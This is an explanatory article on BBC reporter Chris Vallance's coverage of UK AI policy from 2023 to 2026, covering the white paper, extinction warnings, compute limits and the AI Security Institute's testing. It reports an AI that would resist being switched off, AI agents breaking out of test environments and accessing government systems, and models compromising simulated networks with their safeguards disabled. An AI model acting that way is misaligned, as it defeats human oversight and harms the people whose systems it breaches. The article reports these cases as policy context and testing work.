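# Chris Vallance's BBC reporting on UK AI regulation and safety policy

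## Chris Vallance, the BBC and the March 2023 white paper

Chris Vallance is a technology reporter for BBC News. From 2023 he covered the British government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), as ministers first proposed light rules for the technology and then, within months, began to talk about dangers from its most advanced forms. Most of his reports on the subject are short news items that combine an official announcement or an interview with reactions from a few outsiders.

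The UK Government published its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, four months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. A white paper sets out a government's proposed policy before any law is introduced. In this one, ministers proposed that Britain's existing regulators should oversee AI, with no new regulator and, at first, no new legislation.

### The reporter and the rules he works under

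Vallance worked in radio before he covered AI policy. His interviewees for "Pods and Blogs", a programme on BBC Radio 5 Live, included the photojournalist Marcus Bleasdale, who talked about his work in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the Frontline Club's *Bleasdale on the BBC*. By 2008 Vallance was working on iPM, a BBC Radio 4 programme that took story ideas from its listeners. Notes on a talk he gave that October, posted as *Web 2.0* (2008), describe one listener who wrote in about changes to the way police could monitor communications data. iPM took up the story, the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator) later said on another programme that the changes would go a step too far, and newspapers followed. Vallance told his audience that iPM wanted stories outside the mainstream agenda, and experts who were not already listeners. His later work on AI policy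 starts much closer to the official agenda. His BBC bylines list him as a technology reporter and, in later years, as senior technology reporter.

Chris Vallance is not Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser in early 2023 and later became Lord Vallance and science minister. The two are especially easy to confuse in March 2023, when Sir Patrick's review of how Britain should regulate emerging technologies came out. The chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had commissioned it. Research Professional News reported the review's message that Britain had a "12-to-24-month window" for leadership, and the government's promise to move "immediately" on AI regulation. The white paper cites the review as a reason to act quickly. It also takes up one of Sir Patrick's main recommendations, a regulatory sandbox, in which several regulators together help a company bring a new product to market.

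The BBC, Chris Vallance's employer, has a duty of due impartiality. Its editorial guidelines, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?*, define impartiality as "not favouring one side over another" and reflecting all relevant sides of a debate. The word "due" means that the standard depends on the subject, the kind of output and what the audience is likely to expect. According to an older edition of the guidelines, due impartiality often involves more than balancing two opposing views, but it does not require absolute neutrality on every issue. That edition also notes that the BBC's agreement with the government forbids it from expressing its own opinion on public policy. The edition in force in March 2023 dated from 2019, and the trade magazine Broadcast reported its replacement from 1 September 2025. In a news report on a government plan, the duty means stating the plan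 accurately, finding the serious objections and attributing each judgement to someone who holds it, so including a critic does not show that the reporter agrees.

### What the white paper proposed

Michelle Donelan, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, presented the white paper to Parliament. Its main proposal was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan's foreword gives the example of a chatbot, which carries very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. A rule aimed at the underlying model would have to treat both uses alike.

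The UK Government set out five principles for every sector of the economy:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people can find out when and how a system is in use
- fairness
- accountability and governance, meaning that someone answers for what the system does
- contestability and redress, meaning that a person whom an AI decision harms can challenge it

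Existing regulators would interpret these principles for their own fields, under the laws they already enforced. The government kept some central tasks, including monitoring the framework, assessing risks across the economy, and scanning for new trends and gaps. It said this work would not involve creating a new AI regulator. Sandle (2023) reported for Reuters on the day of publication that regulators were to issue practical guidance over the following 12 months.

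The legal status of the principles matters most for judging the criticism. The government initially declined to put them on a statutory footing, which would have meant making them binding through an Act of Parliament. It argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the state's response to new technology. After an initial period, and once parliamentary time allowed, it expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. Such a duty obliges regulators to weigh the principles but does not dictate the outcome, and it places no obligation on the companies that build or use AI. Ministers would not legislate if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked.

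There is some tension in the government's reasoning. Businesses had told officials that the lack of cross-cutting AI rules created uncertainty, and the white paper describes the existing law as a "complex patchwork". The government proposed adding a common set of principles to that patchwork, with central coordination to keep regulators consistent. It was unclear whether they would stay consistent without a legal duty. The government consulted on the plan until 21 June 2023.

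### "UK rules out new AI regulator"

The BBC covered the white paper under this headline. It is unconfirmed whether Vallance wrote the report, and a colleague may well have done so, so it counts as the BBC's report and not as evidence of how he handled the story. It still matters as the starting point of the BBC's coverage. The headline is accurate, but it emphasises something the government had decided against, while the government's own title for the plan stressed innovation.

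The report quotes four people. Donelan argues for the plan, and two others criticise it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, warns of "significant gaps". Simon Elliott, a partner at the law firm Dentons, calls Britain "an outlier". For comparison, the report quotes Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner for the internal market, on the aims of the EU's AI Act, but he does not assess the British plan.

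Birtwistle's objection has good support in the white paper, under which the principles would bind nobody at first and any later duty would fall on regulators alone. He also doubted that existing regulators could do the job without substantial investment. Donelan's foreword lists no money for them, though it lists £900 million for computing facilities, £110 million for a technology fund and £117 million for doctoral places. The government evidently expected to find gaps, since it had made "gap analysis" one of its central tasks.

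It is impossible to tell from the text how much harm would go unaddressed. Existing law already applied to AI in Britain. An employer who screens job applicants with software, for example, must obey equality and data protection law, whatever the status of the five principles. But no regulator is in charge of recruitment as a sector, so no particular body would have been responsible for applying the principles there.

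The institute developed this argument over the following months. In July, Birtwistle and his colleague Matt Davies repeated the phrase, writing that Britain's "diffuse legal and regulatory network for AI currently has significant gaps", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Independent Ada Lovelace Institute Asks UK Government to Firm up AI Regulation*. The institute was concerned that spreading responsibility among existing regulators would leave AI "only partially regulated", according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, and that the government's separate plans to loosen data protection law would weaken existing safeguards. A July 2023 briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute made 18 recommendations for strengthening the framework. By quoting the phrase "significant gaps", the BBC's March report had given readers only the outline of a fairly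 detailed position. Birtwistle later credited ministers with strengthening their "initially light-touch approach" in their February 2024 response to the consultation, in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024).

Elliott's "outlier" is harder to assess because it depends on which countries Britain is compared with. Britain had clearly taken a different approach from the EU. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) contrasts the EU's rules-based legislation with a British framework that rests on a "diffuse network of regulators and laws". China already had binding rules on algorithms in force. But the United States had no general federal law on AI, and the EU's Act was still a proposal in March 2023. Sandle reported that the speed of the technology was complicating work on the Act. Britain was thus one of many countries without an AI statute, though it was more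 unusual in announcing that it did not want one yet.

The government would hardly have disputed that its approach was different. Donelan presented the freedom to depart from EU rules as a benefit of leaving the union, and the white paper promises that the British framework will be compatible with those of other countries. The disagreement was over whether a mid-sized economy gains or loses by setting its own rules. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) took up that question two months later in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. They saw merit in letting each regulator fit its rules to its own sector, but thought that success would depend heavily on decisions taken elsewhere, above all in the EU, and that Britain could end up as a reluctant follower. This is a more careful version of Elliott's worry, and probably a better one, since being different harms a country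 only when its companies have to satisfy two sets of rules at once.

Later events have supported Elliott on one point. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a later assessment of British policy, notes that Britain, unlike the EU, refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as well as its use.

The choice of critics was reasonable. *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023), by the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Public Law Project and the Royal Statistical Society among the bodies whose first reactions were critical, to different degrees, of the plan's lack of ambition, so Birtwistle was not alone. The sourcing was weaker on industry, as no AI company appears in the BBC's report. The government claimed in the white paper that industry had praised its approach, and AI companies stood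 to gain most from light rules. Readers could not learn from any of these companies whether the claim was true or what they would have accepted instead. This hardly amounts to a failure of due impartiality, because Donelan made the case for light rules herself.

The report also does not raise the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, although the idea was in the news. That same week the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The BBC followed the white paper's emphasis. Donelan's foreword names physical harm, national security and mental health, and the executive summary adds privacy, human rights, bias and discrimination. The white paper mentions existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, only briefly in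 a later section, as an improbable risk for officials to monitor.

### The report on 300 million jobs

A day before the white paper, the BBC published "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs". This article is by Vallance; academic authors cite it under his name. It reports an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that AI could take over a quarter of work tasks in the United States and Europe, and could eventually raise the yearly value of goods and services produced worldwide by 7%. The bank's economists estimated what share of the tasks in each occupation a machine could do, and converted the total into full-time jobs. The word "equivalent" in the headline matters because the figure is a measure of work that AI might do, not a forecast that 300 million people would be dismissed.

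Vallance qualified the number with comments from two experts. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies the future of work at Oxford University, told him there was no way to know how many jobs generative AI would replace, and suggested that in some trades it was more likely to lower wages than to reduce the number of workers. Torsten Bell, then head of the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank, advised readers to distrust all firm predictions.

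The ministerial comment in the report came from Donelan, who had told the *Sun* that the government wanted AI to complement the way people work, not disrupt it. Her foreword to the white paper uses almost the same wording, describing a country whose "ways of working are complemented by AI rather than disrupted by it", so the remark was evidently a prepared line for the launch. It expresses an aim, but neither the foreword nor the five principles contain a measure that would stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Vallance's report also included two independent experts, which let readers see that the minister's reassurance was no better a guide to what would happen than the bank's forecast.

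### Whom British reporters quote about AI

It helps to judge these choices against how British news outlets usually cover AI. The best-known study of that coverage is now old: J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen published *An Industry-Led Debate* with the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in 2018. They analysed 760 articles about AI that six British outlets had published in the first eight months of that year, and recorded what had prompted each article and where its sources worked. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with products, announcements or initiatives from industry. A third of the sources had ties to industry, almost twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. The researchers worried that such coverage let companies decide which questions about AI the public would hear.

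Neither of the BBC's reports from March 2023 fits that pattern. The white paper report quotes a minister, a researcher, a commercial lawyer and an EU commissioner. The jobs report did originate with a business, a bank that supplied the estimate, but a university researcher and the head of a think tank assess it. Two articles are far too few to show a change at the BBC. They are also a different kind of news from most of the 2018 sample, because reports on a government announcement quote politicians and policy specialists, just as reports on a new gadget quote its maker. A fairer comparison would be with other reports on AI policy, which Brennen and his colleagues did not examine separately.

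For their 2023 study *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British press headlines from January to May of that year. The period includes the white paper's publication, but they sorted the headlines by theme and did not count who was quoted, so their study cannot update the one-third figure. Industry began to get a larger part in Vallance's own reporting in June, when he interviewed Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty and a member of the government's AI Council.

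## Extinction warnings and a possible ban on powerful AI, May and June 2023

By early June 2023, news about AI focused more on human survival than on jobs and regulators. The shift began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March. The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* reports that the signatories wanted to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had just released, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The article quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed, and a critic, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who complained of a focus on "speculative, futuristic risk" while AI was already harming people. The BBC added both men after the first two versions, which were published about two hours apart, so the earliest readers saw the letter's central claim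 without any outside assessment.

A surviving copy with his byline confirms that Vallance wrote the BBC's June report on the Meta scientist Yann LeCun. It is unconfirmed whether he also wrote the articles on the pause letter and the extinction statement, or conducted the interview with Warner. He may well have done the interview, as his LeCun report refers back to it, but he could equally have been referring to a colleague's work.

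### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories ask the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no policy proposals, which presumably made it easier to sign than a letter demanding a six-month halt.

The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* leads with the heads of the best-known laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It later names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, with LeCun. The BBC gives the number of supporters as "dozens". In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more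 than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The BBC's figure makes the statement look more like the work of a few famous people than it was.

The article does not discuss why three competing companies would warn the public about their own product. Newspapers soon suggested that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that suited them. It is hard to suspect the same of Bengio, a university professor, or of Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning about the technology he had helped to create.

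The article also gives readers little sense of how AI might kill everyone. It takes four scenarios from the Center's website: someone using drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons, misinformation that destabilises society, a small group using AI for surveillance and censorship, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines as they do in the film *Wall-E*. Only the chemical weapons involve mass death directly. The list omits the danger that Hinton had warned about, AI more intelligent than people. Misinformation and concentrated power also worry one of the critics in the article, so the two camps had more in common than its layout suggests.

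LeCun dissents most bluntly, tweeting that the most common reaction of AI researchers to such prophecies is "face palming". Survey evidence only partly supports him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at the top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, but someone who puts it at 5% is hardly dismissing the idea, and the minority was far too large for the warning to be considered eccentric.

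The article ends with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He praised AI for helping paralysed people to walk and for discovering antibiotics, and said he had met the heads of AI companies the week before to discuss "guardrails". He wanted the public to "be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", but named no measure that would justify the reassurance. His answer was still a change from the white paper, which had mentioned existential risk briefly. Two months after the white paper, he was discussing that risk with reporters and other G7 leaders, and in November he hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety.

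### Present harms and future ones

The extinction report again included Narayanan's doubts. He had told the BBC earlier that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise", and that talk of disaster had therefore distracted attention from AI's near-term harms. Elizabeth Renieris, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that she expected such harms to include more biased automated decisions that nobody can contest, more misinformation and more inequality. She also objected that AI companies "free ride" on human writing, art and music, and so move wealth from the public to a few private firms.

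Narayanan's remark about capability was reasonable for the systems of early 2023, none of which caused a disaster of the kind in question. It no longer describes current AI. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network unaided. Taking over a test network is a long way from ending humanity, and the result does not prove the signatories right. But it does make "nowhere near" untenable for the weaponisation of AI, the first scenario on the Center's list.

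Some researchers inside the leading companies have also become more openly pessimistic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements, made under different conditions by people who chose to speak out, so averaging them would be meaningless. They do show that the worry has persisted now that critics can no longer answer it by pointing to how weak the models are.

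Researchers can test Narayanan's other claim, about distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate social harm, or a benefit. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about those harms. A headline like the BBC's therefore probably did little to distract its readers. The experiments don't show whether extinction talk takes up the time of ministers and officials. Narayanan's complaint is more plausible there, because they can work on only a few AI problems at once.

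Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the BBC that people should not set present and future risks against each other, because work on today's problems can help with later ones. He had made the point more fully on Twitter, where he wrote, "Societies can manage multiple risks at once", and called it reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them, as Romo (2023) reported for NPR. Work on some present problems would help more than work on others. A method for finding out why a model produced a given answer could help both a rejected job applicant and a researcher looking for dangerous behaviour, but paying artists whose work went into the training data would not reduce the risk of extinction.

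*Big bang, low bar* argues that a warning of possible catastrophe should need little evidence to be taken seriously. It criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the concerns of Russell and others as "fearmongering" without comparable expertise on its side. By the paper's standard, the BBC was right to give the statement prominence. But that standard does not settle what a government should spend or forbid, and the statement's signatories had offered no view on that.

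### Marc Warner's case for limits

Warner, who had signed the statement, did offer one. His BBC interview, *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, refers to a Downing Street meeting on 1 June. On 5 June, Tech Newsday's *Government AI Council member calls for artificial general intelligence regulation* (2023) summarised his comments.

Warner separates two kinds of AI. Narrow systems do a specific task, such as translating text or searching for cancers in medical images, and he thinks governments can regulate them like existing technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least as smart as a human at "essentially, every task", and he wants different rules for it. He argues that humans dominate the planet mainly because of their intelligence, and that if they build something at least as intelligent as themselves, "nobody in the world" can give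 a good scientific justification for believing it safe. He concludes that there is a risk and that caution is due, but not that disaster is certain.

He therefore argues that AGI needs strong transparency and audit requirements and more built-in safety technology. "At the very least", he wants strong limits on compute, the processing power that goes into these systems. He says governments may at some point decide to "just ban algorithms above a certain complexity or a certain amount of compute", and that this decision should be theirs, not technology companies'.

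The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever builds the system, much as drug regulation does, so it does not depend on an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. For the same reason, it gives little help in deciding how strict a limit should be. It also does not cover the systems ministers had to deal with in 2023. The model behind ChatGPT could translate, summarise and write programs, so it was not narrow, but it fell well short of AGI as Warner defined it.

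Warner (2023) addressed that gap in November in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. He described current development as "on some kind of cusp" between AI that people understand and control and AI that they do not. To explain why control is difficult, he told a story about sending a robot out for coffee. It smashes the door, so he forbids that. Next it steps on the cat, and then it snatches another customer's cup. Every instruction leaves out something a person would have taken for granted, and Warner expects the same trouble when people give much more powerful systems much larger goals. Such a system would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach its goal once it was off.

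Warner was more doubtful about regulation in the lecture than in the interview. He thought that Britain had regulated housing and energy badly, though it understood both far better than AI, and he warned that poor rules "could easily make the problem worse". He set out the cases for strong controls and for open, gradual development without choosing between them. The BBC's headline fairly represented what he had said in June, but that was his firmest position.

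The BBC disclosed Warner's interests, reporting Faculty's statement that it was OpenAI's only technical partner for helping customers use ChatGPT and other OpenAI products safely. It added that Faculty's political connections "have attracted scrutiny", but did not explain what they were. Warner's commercial interests were mixed. A compute limit might have held back OpenAI, Faculty's partner. But light treatment of narrow AI would have suited Faculty, whose tools had forecast demand for NHS services during the pandemic, and demands for safer AI could have brought it customers.

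The article's weakness is its handling of objections. It attributes them only to "some" and "others", and Warner answers each one immediately. Some say that concern about AGI distracts from biased recruitment or facial-recognition software. Warner compares this to having to choose between safe cars and safe aeroplanes: "I want both." Others say that heavy regulation would drive away investors and stifle innovation. He replies that safety could give Britain a competitive advantage, since nobody gets value out of an aeroplane unless its engines work.

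A named critic could have challenged him on both answers. Cars and aeroplanes have separate, well-staffed regulators, whereas the white paper gave AI to bodies with other work to do, and the article notes that it had been criticised for lacking a dedicated watchdog. The engine comparison is weaker still, because an aeroplane without working engines is useless to its owner, while a company can make a great deal of money from an AI system that is dangerous to other people. That is the usual reason for regulating an industry, and it supports Warner's limits but counts against his optimism about competitive advantage.

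The headline's "Government adviser" was accurate, but it made the idea sound official. Warner sat on the AI Council, an independent committee of experts, but spoke for himself. Silicon UK's *Human-Like AI ‘May Face Ban’, Says Government Adviser* attributed the idea to him, while Digital Watch's *UK’s AI Council considers a ban of powerful AI systems* presented it as something the whole committee was considering. The council's influence was about to end. The minutes of the AI Council (2023) still list Warner as a member on 21 June, but on 7 July the UK government (2023) said it would draw on the expertise of "former AI Council members" as part of a wider group.

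### What a fixed compute limit would do

A compute limit is attractive to a regulator because compute, unlike intelligence, can be counted, usually in basic arithmetical operations. A developer can also estimate the total before training begins. The case for a limit also depends on the view that the danger comes from scale. *Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, traces the risk of extinction to "scaling", the effort to reach superhuman AI by building ever larger systems. If that is right, a limit on scale should contain the danger.

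The difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations after *t* years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 1/36 as many after two years, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

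If Britain had adopted a fixed limit in June 2023, a developer working exactly at that limit in December 2026 would have benefited from three and a half years of such gains, a factor of about 530. The estimate is uncertain, but the conclusion would hold even with gains of only threefold a year, which would give a factor of about 47.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A ban on training runs above that level would have allowed all of these models.

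A fixed limit would still hold the richest developers below what they could otherwise build, because at any given moment more compute generally produces a more capable model. That could delay the most dangerous capabilities and give safety researchers more time. Regulators could also use the threshold to trigger audits and tests instead of a ban. Warner's wording does not specify which compute he would count. Anthropic calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a cap on all the compute a company uses, including for experiments, would probably slow efficiency gains, while a cap on each training run would leave the company free to keep looking for them.

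Governments could instead lower the limit over time, but to hold capability steady against sixfold annual gains, they would have to divide the limit by six every year. The rule would soon cover small companies and university laboratories, and inspectors would have many more computers to monitor. A country acting alone would achieve little, since developers elsewhere could continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

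Later advocates of a ban have defined it differently. In October 2025 Hinton joined a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This condition resembles Warner's demand for a scientific justification. Because the ban refers to capability, developers could not evade it by using better algorithms. But it would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had finished building it.

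### Yann LeCun's reply

In mid-June Vallance reported the opposite view. *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't Destroy Jobs forever* (Vallance, 2023) quotes LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calling fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun was speaking to invited journalists about his own research. *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article from what was apparently the same event, in Paris, reports LeCun's prediction that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were a passing fad. More than three years later, developers still build the leading systems on these models.

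LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would overtake people, though it would take "years if not decades", according to Madhyamam's account of his BBC comments, *AI not a threat to humanity, fears preposterously ridiculous*. He disagreed with Warner about what would happen in the meantime. He told the journalists that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He said the same would happen with AI, and that if a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it".

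The comparison assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time and then choose to stop. Engineers could learn from a failed engine and build a better one, but AI developers could not do the same if the first serious failure were catastrophic. Warner doubted that developers would stop. In his Gresham lecture, he described companies and individuals pursuing wealth, fame and power, with an incentive to race. Vallance gave readers some means of judging LeCun's confidence by noting that Hinton and Bengio disagreed, that a government adviser had recently raised the possibility of a ban, and that Meta itself was trying to build systems as capable as humans.

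LeCun has since left Meta but has not changed his mind. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and says some high school students are depressed because they take them seriously. If he is right about the students, their distress is a reason to report such warnings carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

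## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to Labour's plans, June 2023 to December 2026

Vallance's coverage of British AI policy is much harder to trace after the LeCun report. A press index lists his article on the competition regulator's April 2024 warning about partnerships between AI companies. There is no confirmed report by him on Ian Hogarth's taskforce, the Bletchley summit or the open letter criticising it, the AI Safety Institute, the government's response and the Lords report of February 2024, Labour's promised AI bill, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the institute's change of name, or the AI Taskforce of 2026. Surviving copies of BBC pages often lack bylines, so he may have covered some of these.

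### The competition regulator's warning

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments around foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products. It was worried about large technology companies that both supply the computing power model developers need and own the apps and platforms through which people would use the models. These companies can favour their own partners in either role, which could leave customers with less choice, lower quality and higher prices.

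The warning tested the white paper's approach, because the CMA was one of the existing regulators on which the government relied, and it already had legal powers. It used them in five investigations into AI partnerships, which the law firm Linklaters describes in *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. By March 2025 the CMA had closed all five without blocking a deal. In four of them it decided that the partnership did not qualify for review under merger law, so it never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition. This looks like one of the gaps Birtwistle had complained of in the rules that existing regulators enforce, because Parliament wrote merger law with takeovers in mind, and a company can gain a good deal of influence over an AI developer without taking it over.

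### The taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In June 2023 the government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair a taskforce on AI safety research with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a post for the AI Security Institute (2024), Hogarth recalled that the responsible department had one AI researcher when he arrived. Within a year he had a team of more than 30 technical researchers.

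Hogarth gave the BBC an interview after his appointment, though whether Vallance conducted it is unconfirmed. According to Verdict's *Protecting British jobs from AI becoming increasingly difficult warns UK AI head*, he thought it inevitable that more jobs would be automated, with "winners or losers on a global basis". He also refused to dismiss warnings that AI could become an existential threat. Three months earlier, Donelan had said that the government wanted AI to complement people's work. Hogarth was less reassuring, but he told the public more about what the government's own adviser expected.

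Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. World leaders concluded there that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 civil society organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns on how organisations use data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. According to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories objected that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, that a few corporations were shaping the rules behind closed doors, and that the agenda favoured speculative risks over threats "in the here and now".

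The BBC gave the critics a large audience. The organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), does not name the journalists, but it includes a BBC News web page, the six and ten o'clock television news, and a radio service for eight regional BBC stations.

Events have weakened the objection to speculative risks. By November 2026 MPs were citing real incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The objection about who gets heard has held up better. When Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, set out his own plans for AI safety that month, his office named three people from outside government whom he had consulted or was about to consult: the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

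### What the institute tests

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Ministers described ChatGPT's release as "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, tests leading systems before companies release them. In early 2024 it described four main methods. Its researchers use automated sets of questions to measure what a model can do in dangerous fields. Specialists try to break the model's safeguards (red-teaming). "Uplift" studies compare how well people manage a harmful task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute also gives AI agents a goal and software tools, and records how far they get without help.

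Its staff then pass the results to the company, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. The institute's roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies' own checks had evidently not been enough, which is a good reason to have outside testers. But the institute cannot order a company to fix anything.

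It cannot demand access either. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, critics of the voluntary system complained that developers had not provided the pre-release access they had agreed to. They also reported that many evaluators thought current tests served companies better than the public, because companies have a commercial reason to look first for faults that would embarrass them. Access has probably improved since then, but it is still voluntary.

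The institute's current work includes building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model acts as the attacker. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

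The test was easier for the models than a real attack would be. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user of the public versions should not get the same help. It makes sense to measure what a model can do without safeguards, because criminals may get round them or steal the model. Even with these allowances, the models had progressed from a weak network to a hardened one in under eight months.

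### Labour and the promised bill

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the Conservative government made a case for future binding rules on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The same month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report calling fears of extinction exaggerated.

Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has repeatedly delayed the bill. In January 2025 ministers adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations mostly concern computing capacity, data, skills and wider use of AI. On 14 February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its work on cyber attacks and weapons and gained a team on criminal misuse, but ministers said it would not focus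 on bias or freedom of speech. This change moved the institute further from the present harms that concerned the groups behind the Bletchley letter.

Burnham's new administration reorganised the work again in July 2026. It disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led to an urgent question in the Lords about funding and strategy, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. It then set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* also compares this taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce, but its job is very different from that of Hogarth's taskforce. The new body is meant to direct the government's AI strategy, transform public services and promote growth.

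Responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the new taskforce is also based. This puts the government's safety testers beside the people whose job is to spread AI as widely as possible, and the testers could come under pressure to soften bad news, though there is no sign of this so far. On 29 November the institute warned Burnham in a letter that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if it keeps developing as it is now, though the institute called this highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day and had the letter published.

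### Why ministers are waiting

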